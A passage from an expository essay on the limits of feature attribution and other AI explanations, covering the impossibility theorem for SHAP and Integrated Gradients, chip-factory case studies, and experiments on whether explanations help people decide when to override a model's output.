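Lowering the pressure from 150 to 145 lowers the estimate in model A and raises it in model B, but the doctor sees +0.20 with either model.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a whole family of attribution methods has this problem. They treat the operator's question as a hypothesis test. The operator wants to know how the output behaves when input j moves by up to δ from its current value, and has two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the input or that it falls. The operator looks at the scores φ and applies some rule h, where h(φ) is the probability of deciding "falls". Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

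specificity = min over rising models of 1 − h(φ)
sensitivity = min over falling models of h(φ)

Specificity is a rule's lowest chance of a correct decision across all rising models, and sensitivity is its lowest chance across all falling models. An operator who ignores the scores and decides "falls" 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. The two add up to 1 however often the operator guesses "falls", so a rule that gets reliable information from the scores must have a total above 1.

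The theorem covers attribution methods that meet two conditions. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output over a set of reference cases X:

Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Linearity applies when the model is a sum of functions, one per input: f(x) = f_1(x_1) + … + f_n(x_n). Input j must then get the score it would get if f_j were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. Integrated Gradients, a popular method, averages each input's gradient along a straight line from a reference case to the actual case, then multiplies that average by the change in the input.

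The model must also come from a rich enough class. Whatever the output does within δ of the current value, the class has to contain models that do exactly this and then continue outside that range in straight lines. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition easily. Linear models do not, and for them the scores give the right answer. Finally, the inputs must be continuous and some of the reference cases must lie outside the range, but a single training patient is enough. Under these assumptions, every rule satisfies

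specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which means that no rule based on the scores is reliably better than guessing.

The proof constructs models like A and B for any behaviour of the output within the range and any score φ for input j. It defines f_j to follow that behaviour inside the range and continue on one side as a straight line with slope β. By completeness, the input's score is f_j(x_j) − E[f_j(X_j)]. Changing β changes the average over the reference cases without changing anything inside the range, so some value of β gives exactly the score φ. By linearity, adding functions of the other inputs does not change that score.

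There is therefore a rising model and a falling model with the same scores. The rule returns "falls" with the same probability h(φ) for both, so it is right about the rising one with probability 1 − h(φ) and about the falling one with probability h(φ). These probabilities add up to 1, so the rule's worst-case specificity and sensitivity add up to at most 1. An operator who follows the sign of the score does even worse by this measure. Some rising models have negative scores and some falling models have positive ones, so worst-case specificity and sensitivity are both 0.

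The same argument applies to whether an input matters at all. An input can have a large effect nearby even if its score is zero, or no effect there despite a large score. One study of cancer trials, cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on overall survival, but the theorem does not support that inference.

### How often the scores mislead

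A minimum over all models is a harsh standard, since operators don't have to use the worst model in a class. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. They took the simple family f(x) = a·xⁿ − x and drew a from a standard normal distribution. They then checked whether the score at x = 1 had the same sign as the slope there, which is na − 1. If the reference cases average 0, as the proof assumes, the score is a(1 − E[Xⁿ]) − 1. When E[Xⁿ] is between 1/2 and 1, the signs differ for at least a quarter of the models.

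For example, with n = 2, a = 1 and E[X²] = 0.64, the model is x² − x. Its slope at x = 1 is +1, so a small increase in x raises the output, but the score is −0.64. The slope and the score have opposite signs whenever a lies between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens in 31% of draws.

They then tested real networks on eight standard datasets. Five were tables: the origin of wines, credit approvals, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in E. coli bacteria, and the age of abalone (a shellfish). Three were images: handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs. For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random seeds and examined each on the same 20 test cases.

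The recourse task was to decide whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output. The spurious-feature task was to decide whether the output was unusually sensitive to an input, as it would be if a network relied on a watermark. To find the right answers, the researchers ran the network on 20 copies of each case, with the input shifted by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They used the signed score to answer the recourse question and the size of the score to answer the spurious-feature question, with 40 different cut-offs.

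SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments. The choice of reference case affected Integrated Gradients, but no choice was dependable. On the tables, three methods outside the theorem sometimes did much better than guessing. These were the plain gradient, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the case. They also failed in many cases, and an operator could not have told from the scores which cases those were. On the images, all the methods were about as good as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tables are often simple enough for a local slope to be a good guide.

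The image result is less damning than it sounds, because the researchers treated every pixel as a separate input and sampled ten of them for each test, whereas a radiologist looks at whole regions of a heat map and seldom at single pixels. The results on tabular data are a more serious problem for SHAP, because people hope to reason about inputs such as income or blood pressure.

### Small changes, simple models and direct queries

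Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for small enough changes, a test based on the gradient has a sensitivity and specificity of 1, while complete and linear methods still do no better than guessing. In model B, the gradient at 150 is −0.02 per point, which correctly shows that lowering the pressure slightly will raise the estimate. But the gradient would mislead a doctor planning a treatment that takes the patient to 120, where the estimate is only 0.40. The score of +0.20 happens to be exactly right for that change, because in a model with one input it measures the effect of moving to the reference patient's value. A doctor can't tell from either number how large a change it holds for.

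How small a change has to be depends on how sharply the model bends. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) generalises this. Someone who knows the type of model and its output for one case can already rule out some models. An explanation rules out more, and the paper calls it informative if the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of answers on a random sample of other cases. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, but become informative once the user also knows limits on its slope and curvature. SHAP is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree, but becomes informative once the user also knows that the tree's depth is limited to a small number. An operator who has to explain a large black box usually doesn't know any such limits.

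Some newer methods avoid the theorem by giving up its conditions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness as too restrictive, keeps linearity and builds attributions for complicated functions from those for very simple ones. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a ranking of a language model's internal components directly on a goal the user chooses, and point out that the theorem does not apply to a ranking learned this way. But methods outside the theorem can still fail, as LIME and the gradient did on the image data.

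An operator who knows exactly what they want to find out can skip the explanation and run the model again. The doctor could enter 145, 140, 130 and 120 and read off the estimates, which would expose the peak in model B at once. Bilodeau and colleagues got the right answers for their experiments in much the same way. They also worked out how many runs are enough to detect whether an input matters. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the input, and the operator wants to detect any change of at least ε within a range of width δ. With n random queries, the test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

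1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that have to change together. For ten pixels where a watermark might appear, a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 queries, which is still a modest amount of computation.

To query the system directly, the operator needs permission to run altered cases, which a vendor may not give. The guarantee also depends on L, which the operator of a black box can seldom know for certain. Some changes are hard to make realistically. An operator can easily enter a different blood pressure, but it is much harder to produce the X-ray that the same patient would have had without fluid in the lungs.

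### What an average curve averages over

A partial dependence curve averages many direct queries, so the operator loses information. This is why both curves were flat in the product model a × b. More ordinary interactions can also flatten a curve. Suppose that raising an X-ray's contrast by one step raises a network's pneumonia score by 0.05 on images from fixed scanners and lowers it by 0.20 on images from portable ones. If a fifth of the images are from portable scanners, the average effect is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0, and the curve is flat. A technician who relies on this curve and adjusts the contrast of a portable image will change its score by 0.20 per step. In a hospital where half of the images are from portable scanners, the curve for the same network would fall by 0.075 per step.

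Plotting one curve per patient, or one per type of scanner, would reveal the difference. This works well if someone suspects the scanner, but otherwise they have to look through many possible combinations of inputs. In a blog post about a talk by Ulrike von Luxburg, Jessica Hullman describes an extension of SHAP that also scores groups of inputs. It recovers a model faithfully if it scores groups as large as the model's largest interaction, but the number of groups grows quickly with their size. With 30 inputs there are 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, which is too many scores for anyone to take in.

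Correlated inputs cause a different problem. If the pneumonia network takes the patient's age as well as an image, the software calculates the curve's value at age 80 by relabelling every patient as 80, including toddlers. No real patient combines a toddler's image with an age of 80, so the network never trained on such cases and its outputs for them can be almost anything.

Two sensors in one furnace show how far this can distort a curve. Let u and v be their readings in degrees above the furnace's average temperature, and suppose the readings are always equal. Now compare two models:

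f = u
f = 11u − 10v

Both models give the same output whenever u = v, so no test on real data can distinguish them. But their response curves differ. In the first model, the output rises by 1 per degree of u and does not depend on v. In the second, it rises by 11 per degree of u and falls by 10 per degree of v.

The second model's curves correctly show what happens when someone changes one reading and leaves the other alone, for instance by recalibrating a sensor. But they would badly mislead an operator who turns up the heat, because both readings then rise together and the output goes up by only 1 per degree. Averaging only over cases that actually occur would give a slope of 1 for each sensor in each model. That slope correctly predicts the effect of heating the furnace, but it wrongly implies that the first model uses the second sensor. Bilodeau and colleagues note that versions of SHAP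 that average in this way can also assign large scores to irrelevant inputs.

The standard SHAP calculation also mixes values from different cases. *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis* (2025) objects to using Shapley values in chip factories for this reason. To score one manufacturing step, the method has to consider combinations of steps, some of which are physically impossible routes through the factory.

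### When explanations of one output disagree

Two correct explanations of the same output can differ because they start from different reference cases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) shows this with the function x_1·x_2 at the point where both inputs are 1. Starting from a reference case where both inputs are 0, Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of 1/2. Starting from a reference case where x_1 is 1 and x_2 is 0, it gives x_1 a score of 0 and x_2 a score of 1. Software that shows the scores without the reference case leaves out part of their meaning.

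*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a starker example, a constructed model with two continuous inputs. Fixing the first input at 1 determines the prediction, whatever the value of the second, but the first input's SHAP score is 0.

Counterfactual explanations seem more useful to an operator because they describe a change that would produce a different decision, but there are usually many such changes. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, compared several algorithms on one applicant from an Australian credit dataset whom a model had refused. One algorithm changed only the entry for the applicant's bank account, another changed only other investments, a third changed the bank account and the length of time at the current address, and a fourth changed almost everything. Goethals and colleagues warn that a lender can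 choose whichever explanation suits it, since all of them will be technically correct. They also cite research showing that most developers choose between conflicting explanations by arbitrary rules such as personal preference.

This variety is less of a problem for someone operating the model. The result of each counterfactual is known from querying the model directly, and having several gives the operator more changes to choose from. But operators can go wrong by assuming that similar changes will also work. Even if a balance of 14,000 dollars would get the loan approved, a complicated model might reject the application at 15,000, or give a different answer in two years' time.

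*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) argues that providers should check such assumptions and print the results next to the explanation. Its sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks. The card adds that any larger sum will also work as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and that a change of job may alter the decision. An operator could act on this information, but the provider has to be able to calculate where the advice stops working, which is much easier for a small tree than for a large network.

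Explanations can also change when engineers retrain a model on the same data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trace this to correlated inputs. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, a model can rely mainly on one of them, and retraining can produce an equally accurate model that relies mainly on the other. An importance ranking that is faithful to each model then has to reverse the order of the two inputs, so the ranking can stay the same only if it treats them as tied. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties.

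Whether that is good advice depends on what the operator wants to control. Suppose a lender's current model relies on income and its predecessor relied on the ratio of debt to income. Each ranking was correct for its own model, and someone who has to predict the current model needs the current ranking. The average over 25 models doesn't describe any particular one. It is more useful for learning about borrowers, because a difference in rankings that comes from the random seed is not evidence about who repays a loan.

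### Simplified models on new data

Analysts sometimes replace a network with a simpler version they can understand, rather than scoring its inputs. They normally check that the two agree on familiar data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) asked whether they still agree on unfamiliar data, where an operator most needs a prediction.

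Researchers trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the closing brackets in 200,000 strings of nested brackets such as ([]){}. They then simplified the part of each network that finds the matching opening bracket, for example by keeping only the few dimensions along which its internal values varied most. With four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly all the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it.

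A different simplification, which forced the network to attend to one earlier bracket at a time, made the network look better than it was. The simplified version closely matched the original except on strings with deeper nesting than any in training, where the original got about 75% right and the simplified version did slightly better. An analyst could therefore have been too pessimistic or too optimistic about the real network, depending on the simplification.

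Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks they trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps were widest where the network had to use one feature precisely, as in matching brackets, and smaller where many nearby clues pointed to the answer. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) suggests one reason. It describes a network trained to detect an easy feature and a hard one. When reduced to the two dimensions in which its internal values varied most, the network still detected the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four dimensions to detect the hard feature above chance.

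These experiments simplified the insides of networks, so they do not test LIME or response curves. The same caution applies to those methods because they also summarise behaviour on a particular set of cases. A summary that a hospital has checked against last year's images may still be wrong for images from a new scanner.

### A chip factory that followed the scores

Attributions have nonetheless helped to improve a factory. Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, worked with Hitachi ABB, which makes high-power semiconductors in Lenzburg, Switzerland. Its transistor chips go through 200 processes, and the company wanted to know why some batches had so many faulty chips. The researchers trained a model on records of 1,197 batches to predict yield (the share of a batch's chips that pass the final electrical test) from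 3,614 production measurements. They then added up the average size of the SHAP scores for each process.

Most processes had very low importance scores. An implantation process scored highest, at 4.18, followed by an etching process at 2.30. The engineers could not set the measurements in these processes directly, but they could choose which machine ran each one. Averaging the scores by machine pointed to one implantation machine and one etching machine as the best choices.

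Hitachi ABB tested both choices on a new batch of 24 wafers, the silicon discs from which it cuts the chips. It divided the batch into four groups of six and treated them identically except in the two processes. The company rescaled the yields to run from 0 to 100 to keep the real figures secret:

| | Poor etching machine | Recommended etching machine |
|---|---|---|
| Poor implantation machine | 38.2 | 85.7 |
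| Recommended implantation machine | 50.6 | 86.0 |

This is good evidence that the choice of machine mattered, since little else differed between the groups. The engineers also found plausible physical causes. The poor implantation machines tended to contaminate the wafers with particles, and the loading mechanism on one type of etching machine scratched them.

The gain of 47.8 points exaggerates the practical benefit, because it compares the best pair of machines with about the worst. The average for past batches was 82.1, and about half scored above 85.5, so the best group did roughly as well as an ordinary good batch. Hitachi ABB calculated that yield loss was 21.7% lower than the past average, but this figure is based on six wafers from a single batch. The company later applied the method to another chip and reported that yield loss fell by 51.3%, but it compared the months before and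 after the change, with no control group.

Implantation had the higher importance score, but the table shows that changing the etching machine produced nearly all of the gain. Once the company had done that, changing the implantation machine added only 0.3 points. Senoner and colleagues explain that the scores also reflect how often each machine had been in use, and the factory had used its poor implantation machines more often than its poor etching machines. The machines' effects also cannot simply be added together, because one machine cannot ruin a chip that another has already ruined. An engineer who could make only one change and followed the ranking would have picked the wrong one for this batch.

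The scores worked well, however, for deciding what to test, narrowing 200 processes down to two. A standard linear method found the implantation process but missed the etching process, and a decision tree classified one of the worst etching machines as problem-free. Senoner and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different type of model and found the same two processes and the same machines, which is a useful check against rankings that depend on how a model was trained. They did not compare engineers who had the scores with engineers who lacked them, so the study cannot show how much the explanations improved people's decisions.

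*AI Explainability 360* (2021), an account of a software toolkit by its developers, describes a similar success at another chip manufacturer. The developers used a neural network to train a small decision tree that the engineers could read. The tree's top features included certain pressures, acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. An engineer began to control some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%, though the account mentions no control group.

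In both factories, the engineers used a model of the plant to guide changes to the plant itself. They were trying to make better chips rather than change the model's predictions, so the scores did not have to describe the model perfectly. If the scores had pointed to the wrong machine, the test would have shown no improvement, and Hitachi ABB would have lost some time and a few wafers.

The radiologist's hospital wants to change the behaviour of the model itself. Experimenting is easier there than in a chip factory, because staff can easily run a network on thousands of altered images, while each factory trial uses up real wafers. But every chip gets an electrical test that shows whether it works. Rerunning the pneumonia network shows only that its output has moved from 0.87 to 0.60, and the hospital needs a confirmed diagnosis to know whether that is an improvement.

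## Deciding when to override a single output

A radiologist reading a new X-ray has the image, a network's score of 0.87 and perhaps a heat map, and must accept or reject the score before anyone knows whether it is right. To catch an error, the radiologist must read the explanation, judge whether the score is wrong, and act on that judgement.

Each step can fail. A busy radiologist may barely glance at the heat map. If they study it, they learn which parts of the image raised the score, which may not tell them whether the patient has pneumonia. And if they suspect an error, they may still accept the output to protect themselves. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research which found that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A heat map doesn't reduce that risk unless it would also convince a court.

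An operator can over-rely on a system by accepting wrong outputs, or under-rely on it by rejecting right ones. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites 2004 mammogram research in which experienced physicians over-relied on incorrect advice, failing to overrule it in 33% to 48% of cases.

### When overriding pays

Many researchers hope for complementary performance, which means that the operator and the system together do better than either would alone. Suppose the task is a yes-or-no question, so that rejecting a wrong output always gives the right answer. Let p be the share of the system's outputs that are right, a the share of right outputs that the operator accepts, and r the share of wrong outputs that the operator rejects. Then

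accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r

The operator improves on the system only by correcting more errors than they introduce:

(1 − p)·r > p·(1 − a)

If the system is right 90% of the time, an operator who rejects 5% of its right outputs has to catch 45% of the wrong ones to break even. An operator who rejects 12% of the right outputs would do worse than the system even if they caught every error.

An explanation can also raise accuracy without helping anyone spot an error. If it raises the operator's acceptance rate by d for right and wrong outputs alike, accuracy changes by (2p − 1)·d, where p is the proportion of outputs that are right. An 8-point rise in acceptance therefore increases accuracy by 4 points if the system is right 75% of the time, but lowers it by 1.6 points if the system is right only 40% of the time. As a result, an experiment that reports only accuracy may reflect the quality of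 the system more than that of the explanation.

### A model with nothing hidden

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested explanations under unusually favourable conditions. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with help from a simple model. Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw its formula, which was a completely faithful explanation because it was the model itself. One version of the model used two features, adding $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a constant, and another used eight. All participants saw the same apartments and predictions.

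In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people given the eight-feature model as a black box, even though following the predictions more closely would have improved their accuracy.

The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms alone, and its prediction was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected the prediction less than people who could not. The same happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth. An invented apartment has no true price to measure errors against, but for a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the formula made larger errors than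 people with the black box, and people who had no model made the smallest errors.

The formula contained everything participants needed to explain the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted participants from the apartment itself, so they did not notice that it was unusual. A further experiment supports this explanation. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

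The participants were laypeople using a single kind of model, and experts may behave differently. But the formula was useful to the researchers themselves, who saw from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and made up an apartment to exploit this. They were looking for a fault, whereas the participants were trying to price one apartment after another.

### More agreement, right or wrong

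*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions. In all of them, the AI alone had been more accurate than the people it advised, so participants could have improved just by agreeing with it more often. The researchers therefore ran experiments in which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

Crowd workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. About 100 people took part in each condition. For the reviews, the researchers paid an extra bonus for scores above 90%, which nobody could reach just by copying the AI.

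Some participants saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that LIME scored as most influential, and for the law questions it was a short argument by a human expert. On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the AI alone got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%, which is complementary performance because it beats both. Adding the highlights gave 88%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either, and for the reviews, highlights chosen by an expert were not significantly better than the automatic ones.

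On the beer reviews and law questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the averages. On the book reviews, however, people who saw highlights did 5% better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because most people could easily recognise the AI's mistakes there, and learned to trust it less after seeing them.

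They also tried an explanation that argued for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with the AI's uncertain answers, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Some may have doubted the AI without knowing the right answer.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a much stronger AI system in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave advice based on photographs and specifications, and the researchers chose cars so that it was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw explanations written by GPT-5.1.

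With explanations, people accepted 74.6% of the right advice, up from 69.9%. They rejected 37.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 40.0% without explanations, but that difference could be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose by about 3 points because most of the advice was right. Even the best group got only 66.9% of its decisions right, which is less than participants would have achieved by always following the AI. Their overrides introduced an error about twice as often as they corrected one.

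The researchers also tested a different kind of summary by showing some participants the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. They had arranged the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether the two conclusions agreed or not. Even so, participants accepted the advice more readily when they saw agreement, while seeing disagreement did not change their decisions. Overall, showing the separate conclusions reduced rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%.

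### Doctors and a biased model

Greater acceptance of a system's outputs is dangerous when the system is bad. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with systems they had deliberately biased. According to The Hospitalist, hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without.

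According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions and explanations. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce the harm.

The explanations had shown the problem. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that relied on low bone density in patients over 80, and the explanation highlighted this. A clinician who noticed had good reason to ignore the output, but would then have had to diagnose the patient without help. The accuracy figures can't show whether clinicians overlooked the highlights, didn't realise the highlighted features were irrelevant, or ignored the output and still got the diagnosis wrong.

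Explanations may also add little when the model is good. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's predictions, and finally with SmoothGrad heat maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the maps, but the second increase was not statistically significant. It may also have come from practice, since the maps always came last. The review rated this study as one of eight with a low risk of bias, 15.7% of those it assessed.

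Some positive results don't show whether explanations help people catch errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the study included only cases where the advice was correct. With p at 1, any explanation that makes people follow the advice more often will make them more accurate.

### Where heat maps helped

The best evidence that a coarse explanation can improve overrides comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), a study conducted with Siemens. In it, 48 factory workers checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects such as missing components. Every worker saw an AI's quality score and a picture of a faultless board. Some also saw a heat map that marked where the inspected board seemed to differ from the faultless one.

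Workers with the heat map caught 93.0% of the defective boards, compared with 82.0% for workers with the score alone. They also rejected fewer good boards. Their average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to good and defective boards, was 96.3%, compared with 88.6% for workers without the map and 95.6% for the AI alone. Both groups took about five seconds per image.

In a second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heat maps again improved balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%. But radiologists with and without heat maps found the same share of the lesions, 90.4%, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The published averages imply that radiologists reported a lesion in about 23% of the clear images with heat maps and 32% without.

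The two experiments look less alike once right and wrong outputs are separated. The table also includes the used-car experiment:

| Participants | Right outputs accepted, without → with explanation | Wrong outputs rejected, without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 93.5% → 98.6% | 86.4% → 96.9% |
| Radiologists | 72.4% → 82.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% |
| Used-car buyers | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |

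The factory workers improved on both counts, and greater trust in the AI cannot explain that. The radiologists mostly agreed with the AI more often. They accepted 9.7 points more of its right outputs and 6.9 points more of its wrong ones, so the heat maps improved their ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones slightly at best. Agreeing more still helped because the AI was right on 90% of the images. A hospital would welcome fewer false alarms with no loss of detection, but it could not count on the same benefit if a new scanner made the AI less accurate.

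The AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five images in each experiment, so the override rates could have been quite different with another five. Everyone also had the AI's score, so the experiments cannot show whether the workers and radiologists would have done better or worse without it.

### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared performance using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

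It mattered more who was better at the task. When people alone were more accurate than the AI, the combination usually beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the combination usually did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both of these:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
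|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. They advise researchers to pay less attention to explanations. That advice goes further than their result supports, because the average effect of explanations could also be near zero if they help in some tasks and do harm in others. The analysis included too few studies to test, for example, whether the effect of explanations depends on the type of AI.

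In October 2026, the same researchers published a larger analysis limited to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It used 1,955 results from 420 papers, with AI agents searching for the studies and extracting the results. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). This time, people's gains over working alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). The researchers call this finding exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways. People would also gain more if they accepted a good AI's output more often, so the finding does not show that explanations help people catch errors.

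### Can the operator check the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation leads to complementary performance only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that whether it faithfully describes the model's reasoning is largely irrelevant.

In their main example, an AI says that a maze has a way through and highlights a path. Someone who sees only the answer has to trust it or solve the maze, but someone who sees the path can check it by following it. Suppose it takes a minute to solve a maze and five seconds to check a path, every maze has a solution, and the AI's path is right 80% of the time. A person who checks every path and solves a maze only when the path fails will always be right, and will spend an average of 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 17 seconds per maze. If the AI were right only half the time, the average would be 35 seconds, which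 is still less than the minute it takes to solve a maze without the path.

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran experiments with such mazes, and Fok and Weld report that highlighted paths made checking faster on average and led to complementary performance. They list 29 results, including this one, from earlier research on explanations:

| | No complementary performance | Complementary performance with or without explanations | Complementary performance with explanations |
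|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation does not let people verify the answer | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| Explanation lets people verify the answer | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Most of the 24 results in the top row come from feature attributions, for tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. A score for the defendant's age or past arrests cannot establish what they will do next year. The five successes, apart from the mazes, all involved answering questions, where a passage of text could show that an answer was right.

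The Siemens experiment is not on their list, but it fits well. A worker could compare the marked spot with the same spot on the faultless board and see whether a component was missing. The radiologists' heat maps also marked a spot, but the radiologists had no such reference image and still had to decide whether a shadow was a lesion. A heat map can expose a false alarm by marking healthy tissue, but it may give no hint of a lesion that the AI has overlooked.

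The account also explains why faithful explanations failed. The apartment formula showed how the model reached its price, but not what the apartment was worth. The highlighted bones in the hospital trial were a reason to distrust the model, but not evidence about the patient's lungs.

The table is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the studies when the results were already known. They also describe verifiability as a matter of degree that depends on the person, the task and the explanation, which would make it easy to call an explanation verifiable after it has helped. A stricter test would first measure how quickly and reliably people can check the AI's answers and then predict which explanations will improve their decisions.

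Some of the evidence fits less well. On the book reviews, highlighted words helped people with the AI's mistakes, even though Fok and Weld classify such highlights as unverifiable. People could judge these reviews well without help, so their own skill may have mattered more than anything the explanation let them check.

Operators can also benefit from information that doesn't show whether an output is correct. The warning about bathrooms made people look at the apartment more carefully, even though it didn't tell them the right price. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) compared five ways of describing an AI's performance in an experiment with 272 participants. Showing how the AI had performed on earlier cases similar to the current one improved decisions, especially when the AI was confident and wrong, but stating its overall accuracy did not. Although their decisions improved, participants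 did not report understanding the system any better.

This does not refute Fok and Weld, since a record of past performance is not an explanation of an answer. But it means a hospital should not focus only on explanations. If radiologists cannot verify a score of 0.87, knowing that the network was wrong on 15 of the last 40 similar images may help them more than seeing which pixels mattered.

### Deciding before seeing the output

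Another approach, cognitive forcing, makes operators think before they can accept an output, typically by having them make their own decision before they see it. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance but required more effort.

One of the apartment experiments used a similar procedure. Its 1,000 participants estimated the prices of all 12 apartments before they heard about the model, and could then revise their estimates. Seeing the formula no longer made people worse at correcting the model's errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who had already studied each apartment were more likely to notice what was odd about it. These participants also started from their own estimates. In the first two experiments, participants had first guessed the model's prediction, and those who understood the formula best would have started from a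 number that was much too high.

A medical trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026 was less encouraging. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes how researchers gave 48 physicians an AI to help them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Neely does not mention whether they saw explanations, so the trial is evidence about overriding an unreliable system, not about whether explanations make this easier.

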